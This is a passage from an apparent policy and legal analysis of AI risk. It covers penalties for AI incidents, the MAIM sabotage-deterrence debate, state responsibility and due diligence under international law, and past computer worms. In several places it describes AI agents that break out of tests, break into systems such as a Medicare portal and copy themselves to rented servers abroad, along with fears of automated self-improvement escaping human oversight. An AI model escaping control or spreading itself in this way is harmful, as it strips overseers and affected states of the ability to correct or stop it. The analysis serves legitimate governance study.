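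A penalty can also discourage people from writing things down. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that American courts already accept a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it knew of a danger. That helps victims, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason not to want such reports written. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this happening after cyberattacks. Companies kept attacks secret partly because they feared lawsuits, and lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. As a result, insurers lacked the data they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

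The most serious drawback of punishment is that it may lead laboratories to hide smaller incidents, which are largely how governments learn how likely a catastrophe is. In the model, the penalty lowered a well-informed state's chance of catastrophe by only 0.002 percentage points. If fear of that penalty leads laboratories to hide the incidents that would have corrected a state's mistaken belief about the risk, the true chance could stay near 10%.

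A 2025 California law emphasizes reporting over punishment. It caps penalties at $1 million for major incidents, even ones that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A penalty that small is almost useless as a deterrent. Schwarcz and Wolff still support the emphasis on reporting, because records of risks and incidents would eventually help insurers and regulators. However, their evidence comes from cyber insurance. A law could perhaps also combine a modest penalty for an accident with a much larger one for hiding it.

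### Objections to the model

The model treats the state as one person who weighs all the costs, which no state is. This mostly affects whom other states should penalize. A developer may suffer very little from its own agent's crossing. If it would lose only 1, it spends nothing on care, and an expected penalty of 20 cuts the chance of a crossing from 10% to 4.8%. Penalties for ordinary accidents therefore do more good if the company bears them than if only the treasury does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell to make the same point about everyone involved in building and running an agent. Any party that can reduce the harm but faces no liability will invest too little in doing so, and no jurisdiction has yet deliberately divided liability among these parties.

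The exact percentages have no value as forecasts, because nobody knows the true chance of a crossing or how quickly care reduces it. The main result doesn't depend on them, since a fixed penalty matters less as the state's own loss grows, whatever the shape of the curve. A possible loss of 1,000 also gives governments a better reason to investigate risks than an expected penalty of 20 does, though the penalty may still make them investigate risks they would otherwise ignore.

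The model also assumes that the state is risk-neutral, so it considers a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as bad as a certain loss of 10. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) makes the same assumption and leaves out the cost of running the courts. Most governments probably fear a catastrophe more than a risk-neutral state would, so they would take more care even without a penalty, and the penalty would add even less. A leader who is losing a race may instead gamble.

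A race also discourages care, because each month spent on testing lets a rival get ahead. If it in effect triples what a state gives up for each unit of care, the chance of a crossing also triples in every case where the state still takes any care. The well-informed state then accepts a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. Trout finds that AI companies competing for customers face the same pressure and also have overconfident founders, and thinks both distort the companies' care more than the risk of bankruptcy does. A penalty can offset some of the lost lead, but if the rival slows down too, the state doesn't lose its lead.

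Some precautions benefit everyone. A method for detecting an agent that is about to break out would protect every laboratory that used it, but the state that paid for the research would get only part of the benefit. The Institute for Law & AI published this objection in a post by an author who otherwise wants liability at the center of AI governance. Making each state pay for its own accidents would not give it enough reason to fund such research. Governments would still have to fund it jointly, or one of them would have to fund it and give the results away.

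## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if one state races to build AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state which expects this will hold back. Unlike a penalty for a catastrophe, sabotage would come before the damage. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

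### Why rivals would attack

Suppose one state is close to superintelligence and well ahead of everyone else. It could use the system to develop weapons that nobody can match and dominate its rivals, or it could lose control of the system and endanger every country, including itself. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they have reason to stop the project before they know which to expect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that promises of peaceful use would not reassure them, and that the leading projects are exposed to sabotage because they depend on huge data centers and have poor security.

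The threat is mainly deterrence by denial, since the point of the sabotage is to make the project fail. The responses would start small and grow more severe if the rival carried on. The most severe would hit targets that have nothing to do with AI. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such attacks would be deterrence by punishment. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.)

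Hendrycks and his co-authors see the greatest danger in what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They fear that research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, and that people would have little oversight of the resulting systems. According to MIRI, the original paper never defined its red line precisely, but Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. By September 2025, he and Khoja were saying that sabotage "would clearly be warranted" in such a case.

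This red line applies to a decision by a state or a developer to give AI systems computers, let them design their successors and take people out of the work. A model that secretly began to improve itself would cross the Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement, even though nobody had made the decision that MAIM is supposed to deter. Because people can choose not to automate their research, the threat is at least directed at people who can comply. In the United States, a company would probably make that choice, so the government would have to restrain its own companies to avoid an attack.

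### What the target stands to lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage is severe enough to deter a state. A state that defies the threat may lose its AI program, but they consider this "essentially the same" as giving the program up to comply, and defiance also leaves the state a chance of winning the competition.

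Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, trying to build it takes resources worth 10, and giving up is worth nothing. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, the attempt is worth 100(1 − s) − 10 on average, so the state will go ahead unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time.

Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers can go back to an earlier version and continue. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped AI development, though he admits that his sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, arguing that nuclear retaliation was almost certain to devastate its target, whereas an AI developer could rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere.

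Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Rivals could reserve the worst sabotage for especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated research, to push the state toward safer ones. This makes the threat considerably more effective. Suppose the state could instead pursue slower research under human direction, worth 60 at the same cost of 10. Sabotage then needs to work only a little more than 40% of the time to make the slower method the better choice.

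But the improvement depends on rivals letting the slower project approach superintelligence by permitted means, even though the case for MAIM starts from the claim that a superintelligence under a rival's control threatens a state's survival. A state that expects its rivals to attack eventually, whichever method it uses, has little reason to choose the safer one. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that negotiated limits and inspections would solve this problem, so the threat of sabotage would need an agreement to work.

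### Acting on a false alarm

The RAND commentary also warns that a government could start a war by mistake. Mazarr repeats the warning in his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026). He finds it hard to imagine a government having good enough intelligence on a rival's progress to justify an attack, partly because there is no obvious point at which to launch one.

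In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains why intelligence on a rival's AI project would be poor. Governments can track chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are much harder to see. Senior officials in Washington said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. The work is also spread over many laboratories. And a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too, so monitoring may look hostile.

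Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing to superintelligence, when it only wants to offer a national cloud computing service. Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 suspicious projects are forbidden, and an intelligence agency recognizes 90% of those but wrongly accuses 10% of the rest. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

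A state sabotaged because of a false alarm might also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington thinks so, it won't believe their threats of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence for that risk. They argue that frightened states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, and that MAIM would make this safer by having governments discuss their red lines, begin with mild responses and allow inspections. This argument is persuasive only if governments are already inclined to attack, and Mazarr sees little sign that they are. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can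 stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. If Mazarr is right, a doctrine that presents sabotage as self-defense could create the risk of attack that it is supposed to manage.

Inspections would reduce the number of false alarms, but nobody yet knows how to do them well. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for AI. They explain that inspectors under a Cold War treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but that no comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system will do. Abecassis adds that the plan for getting inspections is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't tell when to carry out the threat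 without them.

### A line that may come too late

Abecassis also thinks the red line is in the wrong place. Hendrycks expects automated research to take months to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene, but others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Developers may also automate their research gradually, with no single step alarming enough to justify an attack, a pattern strategists call salami slicing.

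Moving the line back to models that merely could automate AI research would catch much of the ordinary progress that MAIM is meant to permit, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government would also know even less about a new model's abilities than its developers, who can't reliably predict them and often increase them after the main training has finished.

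Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to react. If those projections are wrong, inspections could support an earlier line. They also deny that deterrence requires an exact threshold. American generals have never said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no attacker has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and that uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

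The power grid is weak evidence, because attackers may have left it alone for other reasons. Delaney's example is better, but a pilot near a border knows roughly where the danger begins and can turn around. A government that wants to comply with MAIM has to tell its companies how much of their research they may automate. If it can't find out what its rivals will tolerate, it may restrict the companies more than necessary or hide their work.

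Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to monitor. He acknowledges that the world would then wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Odds and alternatives

Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and puts odds on each. For simplicity he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the one threatening sabotage:

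1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If that happens, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definitions, though, the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, and their probabilities multiply to 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives in. Neither figure includes the case MAIM's defenders hope for, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack.

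RAND researchers developed alternatives in 2026. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, improve its intelligence gathering, and above all make its society and AI infrastructure harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would tempt a rival to strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and aims to avoid disrupting American progress.

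These proposals clash with MAIM over how to protect AI infrastructure. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening it so that nobody would gain by attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardens its project while refusing to negotiate or open up would confirm its hostile intentions. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice and Beijing believed in MAIM, Beijing could mistake a defensive precaution for preparation to dominate China. The promises of restraint and greater openness that Mazarr proposes might help, although he concedes that promises alone would not overcome the distrust.

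Under his strategy, the promise not to attack also gives a developer no reason to keep people involved in AI research, whereas MAIM at least tries to influence that decision. Resilience might not be enough if progress turned out to be sudden.

### Projects nobody watches and systems that spread

MAIM's red line would not have covered the unintended break-ins of 2026, because none of them resulted from fully automated AI research. Even with a broader red line, a rival would have had to notice the danger in time. To prevent the Hugging Face attack, foreign spies would have had to understand the test better than OpenAI's leaders say they did, and intervene within days.

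The threat of sabotage can deter a developer whose project no rival is watching only if the developer fears that one might be. The threat may also encourage secrecy, which leaves fewer outsiders able to notice failing safeguards. Arnold warned in AI Frontiers that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and lose control of it before rivals clearly understood what was happening. In that case, the threat would have failed before rivals knew there was a reason to act on it.

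Sabotage might still help while the runaway system was confined to one data center and the home state could not or would not shut it down. This would be a use of force rather than deterrence. But it might disrupt the staff trying to regain control, and the home state could mistake it for the start of a war.

Once the system had copied itself to rented servers in ten countries, destroying the original data center would leave the copies running. A rival that tried to destroy the copies would be attacking countries that had done nothing wrong, and some copies might be on its own territory. The rival could no longer bring the system back under control by threatening the home state.

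Wildeford and Delaney also ask whom to punish if "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks you". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who would be behind it. That is true of sabotage by states, but Wildeford and Delaney asked about attacks by AI systems, which the reply doesn't cover.

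Early in 2026, Mazarr predicted that serious incidents involving advanced AI, including losses of control, might begin within months. He thought rivals' attacks on each other's AI projects could not remedy such dangers. After the break-in at Hugging Face that July, the company needed OpenAI to identify the agents and share what it knew. The threat of sabotage, like any severe penalty, would discourage such an admission.

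## When a state is legally responsible for what an AI system does

If a foreign AI agent breaks into a government's computers, that government can demand compensation from the agent's home state instead of threatening it. It then has to show that the home state broke international law, which is hard if a private company built the agent and no official wanted the break-in.

Most of the general rules are in the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the commission, a body of legal experts, to write down and develop international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when two conditions hold:

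1. Some conduct, either an action or an omission, is attributable to the state.
2. That conduct breaches an obligation that the state has under international law.

A state is legally responsible for what an AI agent does only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. If an army's agent reads foreign newspapers online, its conduct is attributable to the state but breaches no international obligation. A criminal gang's agent that empties a foreign central bank does enormous harm, but the gang's conduct is not attributable to the state. Technical attribution, which identifies whose agent acted, establishes neither condition. OpenAI's admission established whose agent had entered the Medicare portal, but not whether the United States had any responsibility for it.

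A state cannot use its own law as a defense. The commission's draft commentary, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), explains that conduct can be internationally wrongful even if national law required it. If an agent escaped from a test that its home state had licensed, the license would therefore not be a defense for that state.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

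The International Law Commission notes that states can act only through people, so a state can be responsible for what an AI agent does only through whoever deployed the agent or failed to stop it. The commission's Articles on State Responsibility have no special rules for software. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, applies their general rules to hacking, and lawyers can apply them to AI agents in the same way. Five of those rules are relevant here.

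Article 4 covers state organs, which include ministries, armies, courts and local councils. If officers at a military laboratory test a hacking agent and it breaks into a foreign hospital's network, the test is the state's conduct, regardless of the officers' rank or what they expected the agent to do.

Article 5 covers companies that exercise governmental authority under a national law. For example, a statute might empower a security company to disable servers that criminals use. The conduct of the company's AI agent is attributable to the state if the agent disables an innocent foreign server while carrying out this task, but not if the company uses the same agent to spy on a competitor.

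Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and of these companies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Soviet Union could not have escaped responsibility for the U-2 that Grechko shot down over Cuba by proving that Moscow had forbidden him to fire. A state would likewise be responsible if an officer with orders only to watch a foreign network let an AI agent alter files on it. The drafters had disobedient officials in mind, and an AI agent is not an official. But the state should still be responsible when an agent ignores its instructions, because the officers who launched the agent were acting for the state.

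Article 8 covers private conduct under a state's instructions, direction or control, such as an intelligence service paying a company to send its AI agents into a foreign ministry. Courts have interpreted control narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It still refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because nobody had proved that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, a government that funds an AI laboratory or buys its models does not become responsible for everything the laboratory's agents do.

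Responsibility is harder to determine when a ministry hires a company to collect foreign health statistics and the company's AI agent hacks a website to get them. In the final version of its commentary, the commission says that a state which gives lawful instructions to outsiders generally doesn't take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. It would ask whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Hacking the website that holds the statistics looks incidental to collecting them, so the ministry could well be responsible even if it never imagined the break-in.

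Finally, under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice treated it from then on as Iran's act. Similarly, if a company's AI agent accidentally copied a neighboring state's defense plans, a government would adopt that conduct by announcing that the operation had been its own. Quietly reading the plans would probably not be enough. Investigating a break-in and handing over the records does not count as adopting it either, so this rule gives a government no reason to refuse to cooperate.

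Legal scholars disagree about whether greater autonomy breaks the link between a system's conduct and the state. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on public law, Bérénice Boutin sees no break when people direct the system, when it operates within a set mandate and people can override it, or when it only assists human decisions. In each case, the commander's decision to deploy the system connects its conduct to the state. Boutin's *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* also covers military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Verfassungsblog criticizes her reliance on causation, which it considers irrelevant to state responsibility. Other scholars would treat a fully autonomous weapon that can rewrite its own rules as an agent of the state, much like a state organ.

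The objection is right about attribution, because Article 4 depends on who acted and not on what the action caused. But causation matters when a court decides which harm the state must pay for. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates two questions courts ask about causation, whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. An unpredictable agent makes foreseeability much harder to judge.

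### Accidents, intent and force majeure

The Articles contain no general defense that the break-in was an accident. The commission distinguishes primary rules, which set states' obligations, from secondary rules, which determine what follows when a state breaches one. The Articles are secondary rules, so whether a breach requires intent, carelessness or neither depends on the primary rule at issue.

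Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group, so no state could commit it through a software error alone. Other obligations have no mental element, and for those, according to the commission's final commentary, only the act counts. A state can therefore answer some accusations, but not others, by showing that nobody ordered the act. The Articles do not generally require damage, so a state that has promised by treaty to pass a law breaks the treaty by not passing it, even if nobody suffers.

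Force majeure, in Article 23, is the closest thing to a general accident defense. It excuses a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The state cannot use this defense if its own conduct produced the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

An army whose agent unexpectedly broke out of a test would struggle to meet nearly every part of this definition. The breakout may have been unforeseen, but complying was not impossible, since the army could have kept the agent off the internet or not run the test. The army also created the situation, and if it knew that such agents are unpredictable, it arguably assumed the risk.

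Sabotage is the best candidate for force majeure. Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly takes over a well-protected military system and turns it on a third country. The army that owned the system could argue that it lost control through no fault of its own. An opponent could still reply that anyone who relies on autonomous weapons should expect tampering.

The defense also weakens each time a similar incident happens. Two navies whose autonomous vessels triggered each other to fire might have called it unforeseeable in 2015, but could hardly do so now. Even if the plea succeeds, under Article 27 the state must comply with its obligation again as soon as it can, and the question of compensation stays open.

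### Autonomous vessels that sink two warships

Scholars of AI accidents in the use of force describe a hypothetical case in which an attack is easy to attribute to a state, but it is harder to establish that the state breached international law. State A deploys autonomous underwater vehicles that fire missiles when they detect an attack or an imminent threat of one. Two of state B's warships sail lawfully through A's coastal waters. The vehicles malfunction, mistake the passage for an imminent attack and sink both ships.

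The vehicles belong to A's navy, so the sinking is A's conduct. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in a few cases, such as self-defense, and B had not attacked. On a strict reading, A broke the Charter no matter how carefully it had tested its vehicles. On a more lenient reading, an honest and objectively reasonable mistake about an attack is not a breach.

Neither the Charter nor the Articles settle which reading is right, and governments have rarely had to choose. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and Britain, France, Germany and several other states seemed to agree. The argument for the lenient reading is that a commander under threat must decide within minutes on poor information. That argument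 is weaker for A, because its navy had months to test the vehicles before anyone was in danger.

On the lenient reading, A's defense depends on how carefully it prepared. A reasonable state would train the vehicles on enough good data, test them in realistic conditions and review whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war. Some scholars would add that the state should try to hack the vehicles and test them against other autonomous systems. They would also make A prove that it did all of this, which is sensible because A has the records. A state that took all these steps would probably have found the fault before deployment, so the defense is likely to fail if the fault was found only afterward.

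If A and B had already been at war, the sinking would probably have been lawful, because warships are legitimate targets. If another state had secretly corrupted the training data, A might still be responsible, as long as a reasonable test would have revealed the problem. The other state could also be responsible if it could have foreseen that the vehicles might fire on someone.

Settling the standard now could prevent a war. If B knows in advance what A has to prove and what B can claim, it has an alternative to shooting back. According to International Law Blog, the law is relying increasingly on effects, causation and foreseeability. That would help a victim like B, which knows the ships were sunk but not what A's officers were thinking.

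### The duty to control private developers

On the public evidence, none of the 2026 break-ins by American companies' AI agents would be attributable to the United States. No known law gave the companies governmental authority for these tests, no official is known to have directed the intrusions, and the US government did not adopt them as its own. An injured state would have to argue that the United States breached its own duty of due diligence. Three cases that long predate AI agents explain most of what that duty requires.

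The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose sulfur dioxide crossed the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It made Canada responsible for the smelter's future conduct, limited the emissions and required instruments to monitor them.

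*Corfu Channel* depended on whether Albania knew about mines in its waters. Two British destroyers hit them in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The judges inferred this knowledge from the close watch Albania kept on the channel and from evidence that its lookouts would have seen the minelaying, not merely from its control of the waters.

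They also said that a victim could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controls the territory where the proof is. This would help a government whose attacker's records are all in a foreign data center, but that government would still need some evidence that the home state's officials knew, and not only the company.

*Pulp Mills* gives the clearest account of the measures a state must take. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized paper pulp mills on a river the two countries share. In 2010 the International Court of Justice explained that due diligence means adopting suitable rules, enforcing them vigilantly and monitoring private operators as well as public ones. It also held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border. Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution of the river,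 but the court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina before authorizing the mills.

For AI, similar measures could include rules on how companies isolate hacking agents, inspections to check that they follow the rules, and a legal power to stop a test. A state that took these measures would not be responsible just because one agent escaped. Due diligence requires only reasonable effort, so it is closer to the negligence rule for companies than to strict liability.

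States disagree about whether any of this applies to computer networks. The United States and Britain have said that there is too little state practice to establish a binding due diligence rule for cyberspace. New Zealand is not yet convinced that such a rule exists, and Israel takes a similar view. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan accept the duty. The doubters mostly say that the rule has not developed yet, so they could still accept it later, and they support a voluntary UN norm with similar content. But the United States was the home state in nearly all the unintended crossings of 2026. Australia would have to persuade it that the duty exists before arguing about whether the United States had met it.

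*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a broader basis for responsibility, arguing that states already have a positive obligation to regulate AI, even without scientific agreement about how dangerous it is. If an AI system violates the right to life, the state would also have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. The paper also argues that designers would not be excused because they couldn't predict what their system would do. Going ahead when they knew they couldn't predict this should increase their responsibility.

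That last point is persuasive, and it rebuts the claim by a developer that every new kind of escape is unforeseeable. The claim about states is more ambitious. If governments accepted it, a home state could break the law by ignoring the risk, even if no accident had happened yet. But it is an interpretation of existing law, and states that doubt that due diligence is required in cyberspace are unlikely to accept a more demanding duty.

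### One break-in, before and after three warnings

Suppose a private company in state A tests an agent it built to collect public data, and the agent breaks into a government system in state B. No agent from A has done this before, and A's officials don't know about the test.

B would most likely lose a claim against A. It cannot attribute the break-in to A. It could argue that A should have supervised the company, but A had no warning and so had little reason to think the test was dangerous. The harm may also be too small, because the *Trail Smelter* tribunal required serious consequences and an intrusion as minor as the one at the Medicare portal probably has none.

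A's legal position changes as soon as it learns of the break-in. If the agent is still inside B's system and A can stop it, doing nothing would be an omission much like Albania's silence about the mines. B should notify A's government as well as the company, since a letter to the chief executive does not prove that any official knew.

Suppose that A's government has learned of three earlier break-ins by its companies' agents and has done nothing about them. A fourth agent then shuts down B's benefits system for a week. A might object that it didn't know about this particular agent, while Albania must have known about the mines. B would do better to rely on *Trail Smelter*, where the danger came from a continuing activity that everyone knew about. In a 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state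 learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. The court was interpreting a specific treaty, but its reasoning favors B.

B would have a good claim in this version, at least if A accepts that due diligence applies to cyberspace. The claim would be weaker if the three earlier agents had escaped from hacking tests and the fourth was only summarizing documents, because a warning about one kind of activity may not be a warning about another. It would also be weaker if A had responded to the earlier break-ins with rules and inspections that the company evaded.

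American officials have had warnings of their own since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026. The Medicare break-in is a poor test case because it happened before those disclosures. A serious intrusion in 2027 would be a much better one.

B would still need a court or tribunal that could hear the claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. The smelter dispute went to arbitration because Canada and the United States both agreed to it.

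### Liability without fault for satellites

Governments have accepted a much stricter rule for satellites. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, or even a breach of international law. A state counts as a launching state if the object was launched from its territory, so it can owe compensation for a private company's satellite. The convention does require fault for collisions in space.

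The best-known claim followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million finding and removing the debris, and claimed about C$6 million of that amount. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability. Even under the strict rule, Canada waited and negotiated for three years and recovered only about a fifth of its costs.

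A similar convention for AI would change the legal outcome of the break-in that came without warning. B would have to prove only that the agent came from A and how much damage it did. A would have an incentive to regulate its companies from the start, since it could no longer avoid liability by not knowing what they were doing. The rule would also help small states that have no spies in foreign laboratories and could never prove what A's officials knew.

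But satellites are easier to trace than AI agents. Few countries can launch them, launches are hard to hide, and states keep registers of what they put into orbit. An AI agent can run on rented servers in one country, using a model from another, for a customer in a third, and an AI convention would have to specify which of these countries pays. The space convention also covers only death, injury and damage to property, so under the same definition B would get nothing if an agent only read confidential files. States accepted absolute liability for satellites when governments did nearly all the launching. The United States might be much less willing to accept it for damage caused by its companies' AI agents.

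### Remedies after the harm is done

If B wins, A must stop any continuing breach and, if circumstances require it, promise not to repeat it. The International Law Commission's Articles also require full reparation for the injury. A would first have to restore the earlier situation as far as possible, for instance by deleting stolen files. It would then have to pay compensation for any remaining financial losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a server. For injuries that can't be valued in money, it might have to apologize.

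If A refuses, B may take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations toward A until A complies. For example, B might stop sharing data it owes A under an agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. They are risky when the evidence is poor, because if A turns out not to be responsible, B has broken the agreement without an excuse.

For an ordinary break-in, these remedies are slow but reasonable. Albania did not settle Britain's claim over the Corfu mines until the 1990s, but Britain could wait. The remedies work less well after a loss of control that nobody can reverse. A cannot stop a system that it no longer controls, or restore what the system has permanently destroyed. Compensation is worth little if the damage exceeds what A can pay, or if A has collapsed. Countermeasures work by changing a government's mind, but A's government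 would already want the system shut down.

Timing is also a problem in the law itself. Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If A left dangerous agents unsupervised for years, B could not claim a completed breach of that obligation until one of the agents caused the harm A was obliged to prevent.

Duties to assess a risk and notify neighbors are more useful in this respect, because a state can break them before anything goes wrong. Uruguay broke its duty to notify when it authorized the pulp mill without first telling Argentina, and Argentina won on that point without proving any pollution. The court decided that its finding of a breach was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina, and the mill stayed open.

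## Self-propagating malicious code and the rules for states in cyberspace

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without further human action. Worms are the closest past case of software doing more than its maker intended, and governments have had almost forty years to decide what to do about them. Each of the four worms below resulted from three decisions: to build the program, to release it, and to let it spread without effective limits. The damage figures are rough, as the range for the first one suggests.

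| Worm | Released | Spread | Estimated damage | Those held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million | Its author: probation, community service and a fine of $10,050 |
| Stuxnet | From 2009, discovered in June 2010 | About 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, little elsewhere | Nobody |
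| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Hundreds of millions to several billion dollars | US charges against three North Koreans |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Hundreds of organizations worldwide | More than $10 billion | US charges against six Russian officers, US and EU sanctions |

### Who decided what

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote his worm to show how weak computer security was, and put nothing destructive in it. He released it from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. He had included a check to keep copies from piling up on the same machine, but weakened the check because he expected administrators to use it to keep the worm out. Computers across the United States filled up with copies and stopped working. Morris and a friend anonymously sent instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged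 that the instructions arrived too late.

Morris argued that he had never meant to do any damage. In 1991 an appeals court ruled that this was no defense, because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter other people's computers without permission, and they had proved it. In effect, he was guilty because he released the worm, regardless of how badly he had misjudged its spread.

The makers of Stuxnet wanted to wreck the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built and released it, though neither has admitted doing so. Its makers were more careful than Morris. Stuxnet damaged only equipment that matched the plant's, and it was set to stop spreading in June 2012. It still reached computers in more than 100 countries, though it did nothing on most of them.

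American officials told the New York Times in 2012 that a programming error had let the Stuxnet worm out of Natanz, and that President Obama continued the operation after learning of the escape. But researchers at the security company Symantec traced the outbreak to five organizations in Iran that the attackers had infected first. If they are right, the wider spread was a predictable result of how the attackers chose to get into Natanz. The best-known conviction connected with Stuxnet is that of James Cartwright, an American general whom Obama pardoned for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

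The WannaCry worm locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for releasing it, but the US National Security Agency had built an essential part of the worm, a tool that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had discovered and kept secret for its own use. According to *MACI NotPetya* (Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, 2023), Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tools a month later, and WannaCry struck in May, when many organizations had still not installed the fix.

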